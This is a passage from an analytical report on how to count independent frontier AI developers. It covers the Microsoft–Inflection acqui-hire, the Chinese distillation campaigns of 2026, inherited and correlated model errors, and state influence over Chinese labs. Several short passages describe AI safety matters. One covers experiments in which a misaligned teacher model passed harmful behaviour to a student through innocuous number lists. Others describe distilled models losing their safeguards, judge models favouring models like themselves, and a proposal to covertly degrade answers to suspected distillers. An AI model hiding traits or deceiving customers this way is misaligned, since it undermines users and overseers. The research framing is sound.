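- Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.
- It paid about $30 million more for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the mass hiring.
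- It enlarged a line of credit that it already provided to Inflection, and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
- It promised to lend Inflection some of its own former employees for a while, as technical support.

Microsoft also gained access to compute clusters, but the CMA redacted the terms. Inflection now had far fewer people to use its machines, and it asked its cloud provider, CoreWeave, for a partial refund.

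Inflection's investors got the kind of payout that usually follows the sale of a company. According to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024), Inflection used the licence fee to pay some of them 1.5 times what they had invested. At that rate, the $620 million fee would cover about $413 million of investment, less than a third of what Inflection raised in 2023 alone. Either the rest of the money came from elsewhere or other investors got different terms.

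Microsoft did not take over the company, the Pi brand or Pi's users. It told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot because it had already built Copilot. Hoffman, who was also on Microsoft's board, stayed at Inflection as a director. Sean White, a former Mozilla executive, became chief executive.

Four months earlier, OpenAI's staff had forced their board to back down by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Inflection's staff actually left, with the company's agreement.

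### What Inflection became

White said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that "We’re an independent company", and he seems to have been right about legal control. Inflection hired new leaders, bought two small software companies and sold its models to businesses, some of which wanted to run them on their own machines. It also trained larger models than before. But White said that Inflection would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips, and called the pursuit of AGI a distraction.

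Inflection now describes its time at the frontier as past. On its website, *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence* calls the company "one of the original frontier LLM (large language model) creators" and lists current work such as fine-tuning and voice. At the time of the deal, Mascarenhas and Holmes described what remained as "a shell of its former self" in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup’s Investors*. That seems fair for a former rival of OpenAI, though harsh given that the company still had products and customers.

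The departures may only have hastened Inflection's exit from the frontier. The CMA thought Inflection would have faced significant challenges in winning customers and achieving its plans even without the deal. It might have run short of money and left the frontier a year or two later, and its staff would perhaps have gone to several developers instead of mostly to one.

Because Inflection survived, people could keep using Pi, although in August 2024 the company announced a limit on free messages to reduce the strain on its chips. Businesses that had built products on an Inflection model still had a supplier. But people could no longer hope that Inflection would match or expose what OpenAI built next.

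The legal safeguards that came with Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation also stayed with the company when its researchers moved to Microsoft. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would likewise be unable to stop a team from leaving.

### Whether hiring a team is a merger

The test in UK merger law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise is defined as the activities of a business, or part of them. A buyer can therefore acquire an enterprise without acquiring the company that ran it. In a case about the ferry company SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a buyer could have assembled by buying equipment and hiring staff separately. The buyer of an enterprise gets more than bare assets because the assets have already worked together and some of the old activity carries on.

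Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Each employee had chosen individually to resign and accept an offer, no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. Hiring from other companies was part of a free labour market. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. Inflection still owned its technology and could sell it to anyone.

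The CMA disagreed. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a model or patent keeps its value only if a capable team keeps developing it. The team was therefore the core of the business, and acquiring nearly all of it could by itself make the deal a merger. Unlike the same number of recruits who had never worked together, these people already shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and they continued at least their consumer work at Microsoft.

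Two details of the deal support the CMA's reading. The waiver had to be in place before Microsoft made its job offers, which is unusual in recruitment. Inflection also needed to borrow back former staff to help its new staff, which suggests that much of its practical knowledge had left with the people who moved.

On 4 September 2024 the CMA nevertheless cleared the deal, because Inflection had not been much of a competitor. Its chatbot accounted for less than 5% of UK web visits to the chatbots in the data, while Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70%. The combined share included ChatGPT because, for this decision, the CMA treated OpenAI as part of Microsoft on the grounds that Microsoft could materially influence it. The CMA later found that Microsoft did not have de facto control of OpenAI. It applied different levels of control to different legal questions, and anyone counting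 developers has to do the same for their own questions.

The CMA's clearance concerned competition for customers. A developer with hardly any customers can still offer a second opinion if it trains its own models, as Inflection did. The CMA had no reason to consider the loss of that second opinion.

Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine the deal. The Dutch authority, ACM, was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant. On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, that a country cannot refer a merger to the Commission if it has no power to review the merger itself. All seven countries then withdrew their requests, which the European Commission (2024) acknowledged on 18 September. The Commission took no decision on the deal, so the withdrawal of the requests is not evidence that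 the deal was harmless. According to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), the Commission still regarded the agreements as "a structural change in the market that amounts to a concentration", the EU's term for a merger, partly because the remaining Inflection would move into a different business.

Brazil's authority, CADE, took longer. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense opened investigation into Microsoft/Inflection transaction* records that it opened its investigation on 19 August 2024, following information published by the CMA. The companies earned too little in Brazil for the law to require notification, but CADE can call in smaller deals. On 13 May 2026 it ordered them to notify this one within 30 days of the decision's publication. José Levi, the lead commissioner, reasoned that an AI start-up's main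 assets are often its intellectual property and skilled staff, so an arrangement that transfers both follows the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition. CADE then cleared the deal without restrictions. Baumert (2026), in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*, reported on 16 July that CADE had found harm to competition unlikely and called the arrangement a "reverse acqui-hire".

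All three authorities thought that Microsoft had in substance acquired a business, and the two that assessed harm found little. The British case prompted the Brazilian one, so these opinions were not wholly separate. The cases also show a weakness in rules based on revenue. Inflection gave its main product away, so its revenue was too low to meet either the British or the Brazilian test, even though it had raised more than a billion dollars to train models.

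### Later deals

Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI, a chatbot company, licensing its technology and hiring specialists from it. Google already trained frontier models, so the deal could not add a developer to the count, but it could remove one if Character.AI no longer had the people to build competitive models. CADE dismissed its case on the deal on the same day that it ordered the Inflection review, partly because so much time had passed. It said that the dismissal did not mean it approved of future deals of this kind, and it opened investigations into Google's deals with two more AI start-ups, Windsurf and Hume AI.

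In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Groq does not develop models, so the deal does not change the count of developers, but it shows how much a licence and staff can be worth compared with the company they came from. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reports that Nvidia paid $20 billion, nearly six times the $3.5 billion at which investors valued the continuing company by August 2026.

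The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, relays a New York Times report that officials could seek fines but will probably not try to undo the deal, and may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong. Stanciuc expects the case to be hard to prove because competition law usually focuses on changes in who controls a company, and Nvidia gained no control of Groq by licensing its technology non-exclusively. The CMA avoided that difficulty with Inflection by asking who controlled the activity. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in January 2026 that his agency had also begun examining whether companies design such deals to escape review (许, *规避反垄断审查？*).

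Nvidia's August 2026 deal with Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models, is closer to the Inflection case. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software that Poolside used to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Poolside told its investors that this was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". This claim is more believable than it would have been for Inflection, because Poolside's three founders are staying and Nvidia is investing another $1 billion at a price that values the rest of the company at $12 billion. But that valuation is weak evidence of what remains at Poolside, because the investor is also the company licensing its software and recruiting its staff. Poolside keeps its software but loses any staff who leave, so whether it still counts as a developer depends mostly on what those 109 people did there.

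### What there is to count

The Inflection case suggests counting teams with the skills, compute and data to train a frontier model, rather than counting companies. Inflection kept its code and a data set it had spent two years building, but it lost most of its team, tried to shed some of its compute, and then stopped competing to build frontier models. White compared the know-how needed to train large models to "alchemical texts", because so much of it passes from person to person rather than through published papers.

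White also claimed that Microsoft could now train such models because it had licensed Inflection's code. Yet two years later, Microsoft's own models still had mostly narrow uses, although it had the code, the people and far more money. It had assigned the former Inflection staff to projects centred on Copilot, and it could use OpenAI's models for the hardest tasks. A company can have everything it needs to develop frontier models but little reason to do so. The deal therefore seems to have ended Inflection's work as a frontier developer without making Microsoft one.

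Inflection's latest model remained on sale after most of the people who made it had left, and it would have scored the same as before, so rankings of existing models would have been slow to show the change. It is more useful to ask who would train the company's next model, and on which machines.

Microsoft's argument about the labour market is also a serious objection to counting teams. Researchers often move between rival developers, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If moving staff can merge two developers, it may seem that the whole industry should count as one developer.

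But those moves usually leave a working team behind. OpenAI went on training frontier models after Anthropic's founders left, so their departure created a second developer. Something similar may be happening at Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati started after leaving her job as OpenAI's technology chief. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built its first model, Inkling, from scratch. The company says Inkling is not the strongest model available, so Thinking Machines does not yet add to the number of frontier developers, but it shows that departing staff can set up another team capable of training a model. When nearly a whole team moves to one employer, and that employer gets a licence to the team's old work and a promise from the old company not to sue, the old company stops being a developer and the new employer may or may not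 become one.

Gradual departures are harder to classify. If 5% of a developer's remaining researchers left for the same rival every month, and nobody replaced them, about 46% would be gone after a year without any deal for a regulator to examine. In practice the developer would hire replacements, and some would learn the work well enough to keep the developer at the frontier. Outsiders might have to wait for its next big model to find out whether it was still there.

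Ordinary job moves can still make developers more alike. People take their methods and assumptions with them, so two teams that regularly exchange staff may train their models in similar ways and make some of the same mistakes. That would make one model a less useful check on the other, even though each developer could still train models and refuse orders on its own.

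## Distillation: Chinese models trained on American models' outputs

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can transfer much more between developers than researchers do when they change jobs and take methods with them. A developer can do it without a shareholding, a contract or permission. In 2026 American officials accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Those companies might rely on American models for their progress, and their models might repeat American models' mistakes, even though a chart of owners and suppliers would show the companies as separate from OpenAI and Anthropic.

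### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. A company that wants to improve its student this way takes roughly five steps:

1. It writes questions about a skill the student lacks, such as repairing faulty code, or has another model write them.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher, usually through an API.
3. It collects the answers and, where it can, the reasoning traces, which are the working that a model writes out before it answers.
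4. It throws away the bad answers. It can run code and check sums automatically, and have another model score the rest.
5. It trains the student to reproduce what is left.

In the last step the student predicts the teacher's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make this quantity smaller:

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gave that token. If the teacher wrote "bronchitis" where the student had given that word a 20% chance, the token adds 1.61 to the total. At 80% it would add 0.22.

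Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a richer signal. Before a language model writes a word, it gives a probability to every word it knows. A teacher might give "bronchitis" 60%, "pneumonia" 35% and "fracture" almost nothing. Someone who sees only the word "bronchitis" doesn't learn that pneumonia was a close second. A developer that can see all the probabilities can train the student to match them, by reducing the gap between the teacher's distribution q and the student's p:

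D = Σᵥ q(v) ln (q(v) ÷ p(v))

The sum covers every word v, and D is zero only when the two models give each word the same probability. Developers can compute D for their own models, and often do when they make a small, cheap version of a large one. Outsiders usually can't, because a company selling access to a model shows them only the text and at most the probabilities of a few likely words. They can ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, but this is expensive and reveals little about the rarer answers.

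AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

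A teacher model can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a problem, the teacher scores the attempt, and training rewards attempts that score well. The student may never see a sentence the teacher wrote, but it still learns the teacher's standard for a good answer, including any errors in the teacher's grading.

### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around that restriction, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter described in Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

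| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The Alibaba exchanges ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 a day across almost 25,000 accounts. A later Tom's Hardware headline, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, gives a figure of 151 million training queries connected to Alibaba.

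Anthropic says that most of this traffic came through resellers, who spread requests over networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and also collected reasoning traces at scale by asking it to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

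In September, three US agencies widened the accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had been extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

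None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. The Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Reuters reported that at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

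Distillation is standard and not illegal in itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method when developers use it on their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is mainly about permission, false accounts and scale. The harsher Chinese defence comes from Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, he accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" for later arrivals.

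### How good the evidence is

Anthropic can see which accounts and networks queried Claude. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. It hasn't published the records. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and uses the same post to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, noted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* that the timing of the announcement fitted the debate over those exports. Anthropic's interest is a reason to want the records checked, but a much weaker reason to think it invented the 16 million exchanges it reported.

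Anthropic can see less of what happened to the answers afterwards. A company might collect millions of them and throw most away, or use them to test its model instead of training it. The US agencies name models that they say were trained on the data, but some of the details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Those models could have helped with later updates to V3, but not with the original versions that made DeepSeek famous. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on.

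Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found distillation in mainstream industrial use. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on dozens more papers. These documents are close to admissions, but most of the projects Reuters describes were small, and the documents don't establish how the companies trained their best models.

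Researchers can also look for traces of distillation in the models themselves. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee et al., 2025) tried to trick models into contradicting their makers about who had built them, and compared the wording of their answers with GPT-4o's. Most of the well-known models tested showed strong signs of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese model from ByteDance. But the internet is now full of text written by ChatGPT, so a model can also pick up its habits from ordinary web pages. When Nature published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that some of the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added such answers at that stage.

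Several of these companies, or people working for them, very likely queried American models on a large scale, in violation of the sellers' terms. How much the answers improved their best models is far less certain.

### Whether the followers could keep pace alone

Informed people disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have made genuine innovations.

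*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), by a team led from DeepSeek, introduced one of those innovations. In its training method, a model answers the same question several times and is rewarded for the answers that beat the group's average. The method needs no second large model to estimate how well each answer should score, and developers in many countries have adopted it. Moonshot modified Muon, a newly published training algorithm, so that it stayed stable in a model with a trillion parameters. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now base products on open Chinese models.

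Part of the disagreement may be about different stages of training. A developer first trains a base model on trillions of tokens of general text, then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it to reason, write code and follow instructions. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek contained 5,000 tokens, together they would equal about 0.005% of that total, so Claude cannot have supplied much of the model's general knowledge. In the later stage, though, 150,000 good examples could matter a lot, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 to teach smaller models to reason like R1.

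*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports what those 800,000 examples achieved. It compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model learned by trial and error, brought it to 47.0%. Training it on R1's worked answers brought it to 72.6%, while R1 itself scored 79.8%. Distillation therefore brought the small model close to R1's score with much less computation than reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier would still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

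*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's style, and human raters found their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but they closed almost none of the gap on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. Current student models start from much better base models and learn from long reasoning traces, so the result probably understates what distillation can do now. It is still a reason to distrust impressive benchmark scores in the areas a company chose to distil. According to DW, Kimi K3 rivals Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks and beats it on some. Moonshot must have done something besides copying to beat the teacher on any of them, but the benchmarks don't show how K3 performs on tasks they don't cover.

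A steady gap between leader and follower doesn't show whether the follower could manage without the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader makes 12 months of progress each year. The follower makes 8 months of progress through its own research, and distillation also closes half of the gap each year. The gap settles at 8 months, because distillation then recovers the 4 months by which the follower's research falls short, and the follower appears to keep pace. If the leader shut off all access, the gap would grow by 4 months a year, reaching 12 months after one year and 16 after two. If the leader stopped improving instead, the follower would catch up within a year through its own research, but whether it could then lead would still be unknown.

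The first case matters to anyone hoping that Chinese developers could replace American ones after a shutdown. The second matters to anyone hoping that an American pause would slow everybody down, but it gives that hope little support, since even a follower that depends heavily on distillation can close the existing gap with the leader before it has to slow down.

Nobody has tested how Chinese developers would do without American models' outputs, because access has never really closed. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers led to a market in proxies. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, argued in April that capabilities built through distillation may not last as developers get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He may be right about new skills, but a company keeps the answers it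 has already collected and can use its own improved model to produce more. If access did close, the accused companies seem most likely to fall further behind in the skills they had been copying but keep improving. I would not put much confidence in any specific estimate of how many months behind they would fall.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If a teacher model's answers wrongly describe a certain drug as safe in pregnancy, a student model trained on those answers will tend to make the same mistake. Researchers have also found that a student can inherit a trait from its teacher even when the training data contain no visible sign of it.

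In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. They repeated the experiment with a model they had trained to behave badly, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

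This worked reliably only when teacher and student had the same base model. The effect mostly disappeared with different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose two networks start from identical weights and one takes a small training step. Training the other to imitate it, on any data, then moves the second network in a direction that cannot take it further from the first one's goal. This does not hold for networks that start from different weights.

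Later work has made the effect look less robust. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in Google's Gemma 3 but found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The proof by Cloud and colleagues doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only very small training steps and doesn't predict how large the effect will be in practice.

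For Claude and Kimi, the condition about base models matters more than this argument. Moonshot trained its own base model, so Claude's hidden traits are unlikely to have reached Kimi through innocent-looking data. The risk is greater among the many companies that start from the same open model, such as a Qwen model, and train on each other's outputs. An American product built on a Chinese open model has an even closer tie, since it starts from that model's weights.

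### Shared mistakes without a shared teacher

If a Chinese model and an American one made the same mistakes, that would not prove distillation, because models can become alike without it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared image-recognition networks with different designs, none of which had been trained on another's outputs. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures far more often than chance would produce, while humans and networks did so only slightly more often than chance. The networks had learned from much the same photographs, in much the same way.

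Language models share even more, because their developers collect overlapping parts of the internet, read the same papers and aim at the same benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs were different.

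Some of that agreement is harmless. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did this with a measure that, in simplified form, is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. Suppose instead that both are right on 72% and give the same wrong answer on 8%. Their agreement is then 80%, and their similarity is 0.147 ÷ 0.347, or about 0.42.

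Someone seeking a second opinion loses more than that figure may suggest. In the example, the second model confirms 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with about 7% if their errors were unrelated.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, which is a problem for a company that uses one developer's model to assess another's. Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the responses described time as a river or a weaver.

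None of these studies isolates the effect of the campaigns alleged in 2026. Distillation may account for some of the similarity between newer language models, but so may training on web pages full of chatbot text. Researchers could estimate the effect fairly by comparing pairs of equally accurate models to see whether Kimi shares more mistakes with Claude than, say, Gemini does. If the rates were similar, a hospital would gain about as much from checking Claude with Kimi as with Gemini, whatever Moonshot had copied. The hospital could run a small version of this test itself by giving all three models several hundred of its own past cases and counting how often each pair made the same mistake.

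### What a teacher's company can command

A student model can inherit its teacher's mistakes even when the teacher's developer has no control over the student's developer. Anthropic's managers cannot tell Moonshot to withdraw a model, change its prices or refuse a customer, even if every example in Kimi's later training came from Claude. They earn nothing from Kimi's success. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the models Moonshot had already trained would keep working.

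The student's developer also chooses what the student inherits. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects in line with Chinese censorship. The resulting model would reason about code much as Claude does but differ sharply from it on Chinese politics. Anthropic also expects illicitly distilled models to lose the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If so, a student could have its teacher's abilities and blind spots but not its safeguards, and anyone worried about the most reckless developer would have to count the student separately.

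The teacher's company has one way to affect a student deliberately. The US agencies recommend that American developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without being able to tell. A developer that did this well could plant errors in a competitor's model, which most minority shareholders could not do. But this would be sabotage rather than control, since the competitor could filter the answers, buy them elsewhere or stop asking. It would also make the student a worse second opinion, because the student would make some errors that the teacher never makes in its answers to anyone else.

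## Chinese developers and the party-state

Anthropic cannot command Moonshot, however much of Kimi's training data came from Claude. The Chinese government might be able to command Moonshot and its domestic rivals at the same time. If so, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei would count as one developer for anyone hoping that a developer would refuse an order, although they would still be seven for a customer comparing prices. Political scientists call China's system a party-state because the Communist Party runs the ministries, courts and army without competing with other parties for power.

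### Who owns them

None of the seven is a state-owned enterprise in the usual sense, though state money has been flowing into the smaller ones.

DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, raising around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion (Jiang and Chen, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, despite speculation that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round.

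A second round that autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) describes how Liang kept control. The new investors put their money into a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, and they get no votes. A company 99% owned by Liang holds only 0.0001% of the partnership but presumably runs it as general partner, a role that gives control of a Chinese limited partnership regardless of how little the general partner has contributed. Investors in the first round had accepted similar terms, and The Information reported that they also promised to hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The one exception was a national AI fund, which invested directly.

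State investors, including the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied about 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% of its second. Their combined holding works out at roughly 5% of the company. Tencent, which trains its own models, put 10 billion yuan into each round and should own nearly 4%. That stake is too small to greatly weaken its motive to compete with DeepSeek.

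Alibaba once held a much larger stake in Moonshot, about 36% according to its annual report for the year to March 2024. At that level, Alibaba recovered $36 of every $100 of profit that Kimi took from Alibaba's own Qwen models, whereas Google recovers $13.40 of every $100 that Anthropic takes from it. Moonshot has sold new shares several times since, which will have diluted Alibaba's stake. Alibaba and Tencent backed Moonshot's funding round of more than $700 million in February 2026, according to the technology site DoNews.

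Moonshot has also been adding state investors. In July 2026 Bianews, another Chinese technology site, reported that a fund connected to the national social security system had become a shareholder. *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Moonshot hoped state-backed shareholders and a new corporate structure would help it get regulators' approval to list in Hong Kong. The old structure included an offshore company that Moonshot had used to raise dollars from foreign investors.

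| Developer | Who runs it on paper | Other notable holders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | State investors (about 5%), Tencent (nearly 4%) |
| Moonshot | Its founders | Alibaba, Tencent, state-backed funds |
| Zhipu | Its founders; listed in Hong Kong | Alibaba, Tencent, several cities' state funds |
| Alibaba | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors | Public investors |
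| Tencent | Its founder and managers | Prosus, a Dutch investment company (more than a fifth) |
| ByteDance | Its founder, Zhang Yiming, through shares with extra votes | Employees and foreign investors |
| Huawei | A union committee that holds nearly all the shares for employees | None disclosed |

Huawei's ownership is the most disputed. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) that employees have only a contractual right to a share of profits. A trade union committee holds most of the company's shares. Chinese trade unions answer to higher union bodies and ultimately to the party, so if Huawei's committee worked like an ordinary union, the company would effectively be state-owned. Huawei rejects this and says that its employees own it.

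Under the test of control, then, the other six developers have different people in charge, and none of the seven can command another. Any argument for counting the seven as one has to rest on powers the state has over them despite owning little of them.

### Party committees and golden shares

Chinese company law requires companies to let party members form an organisation and to provide the conditions for its work. Under the party constitution, any workplace with three or more full party members should have one. Its powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the party constitution gives the organisation the weaker role of carrying out party policy, seeing that the company obeys the law and promoting its "healthy development". The organisation has no legal right to choose the chief executive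 or approve the budget.

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei all have party committees. There appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which one of these committees decided what an AI model should do or when to release it, so their power over those decisions remains only formal. Because its members include managers and it gives officials a regular way to tell them what Beijing wants, a committee could still influence a company without taking a vote, and outsiders would see very little of that influence.

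A golden share is a small state shareholding with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. It then appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A similar fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. An ordinary investor with 1% would fall far short of the lowest level of control the UK recognises, but one with a third of the board seats might reach it.

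The state seems to have taken these shares mainly to oversee the subsidiaries' news and video services, which the party has always wanted to supervise. No published account shows a state director blocking an AI model. But ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, answers questions that people used to take to a news app, so officials have an obvious reason to use the same board seat to oversee Doubao too.

The national AI fund's direct stake in DeepSeek looks a little like a golden share. The fund put about 1 billion yuan into the first round for a holding of around 0.25%, and did not have to give its votes to Liang. The reports on the two rounds mention no veto or board seat, and without one, the fund's 0.25% of the votes would be too small to decide anything.

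### Registration, export controls and intelligence law

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has a more direct power. Since August 2023 a company has had to register a generative AI service that could influence public opinion before it offers the service to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard explains how to prepare:

- The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including threats to the socialist system.
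- It samples the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable.
- It also tests the model on questions that it should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- On a set of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, it must refuse no more than 5%.

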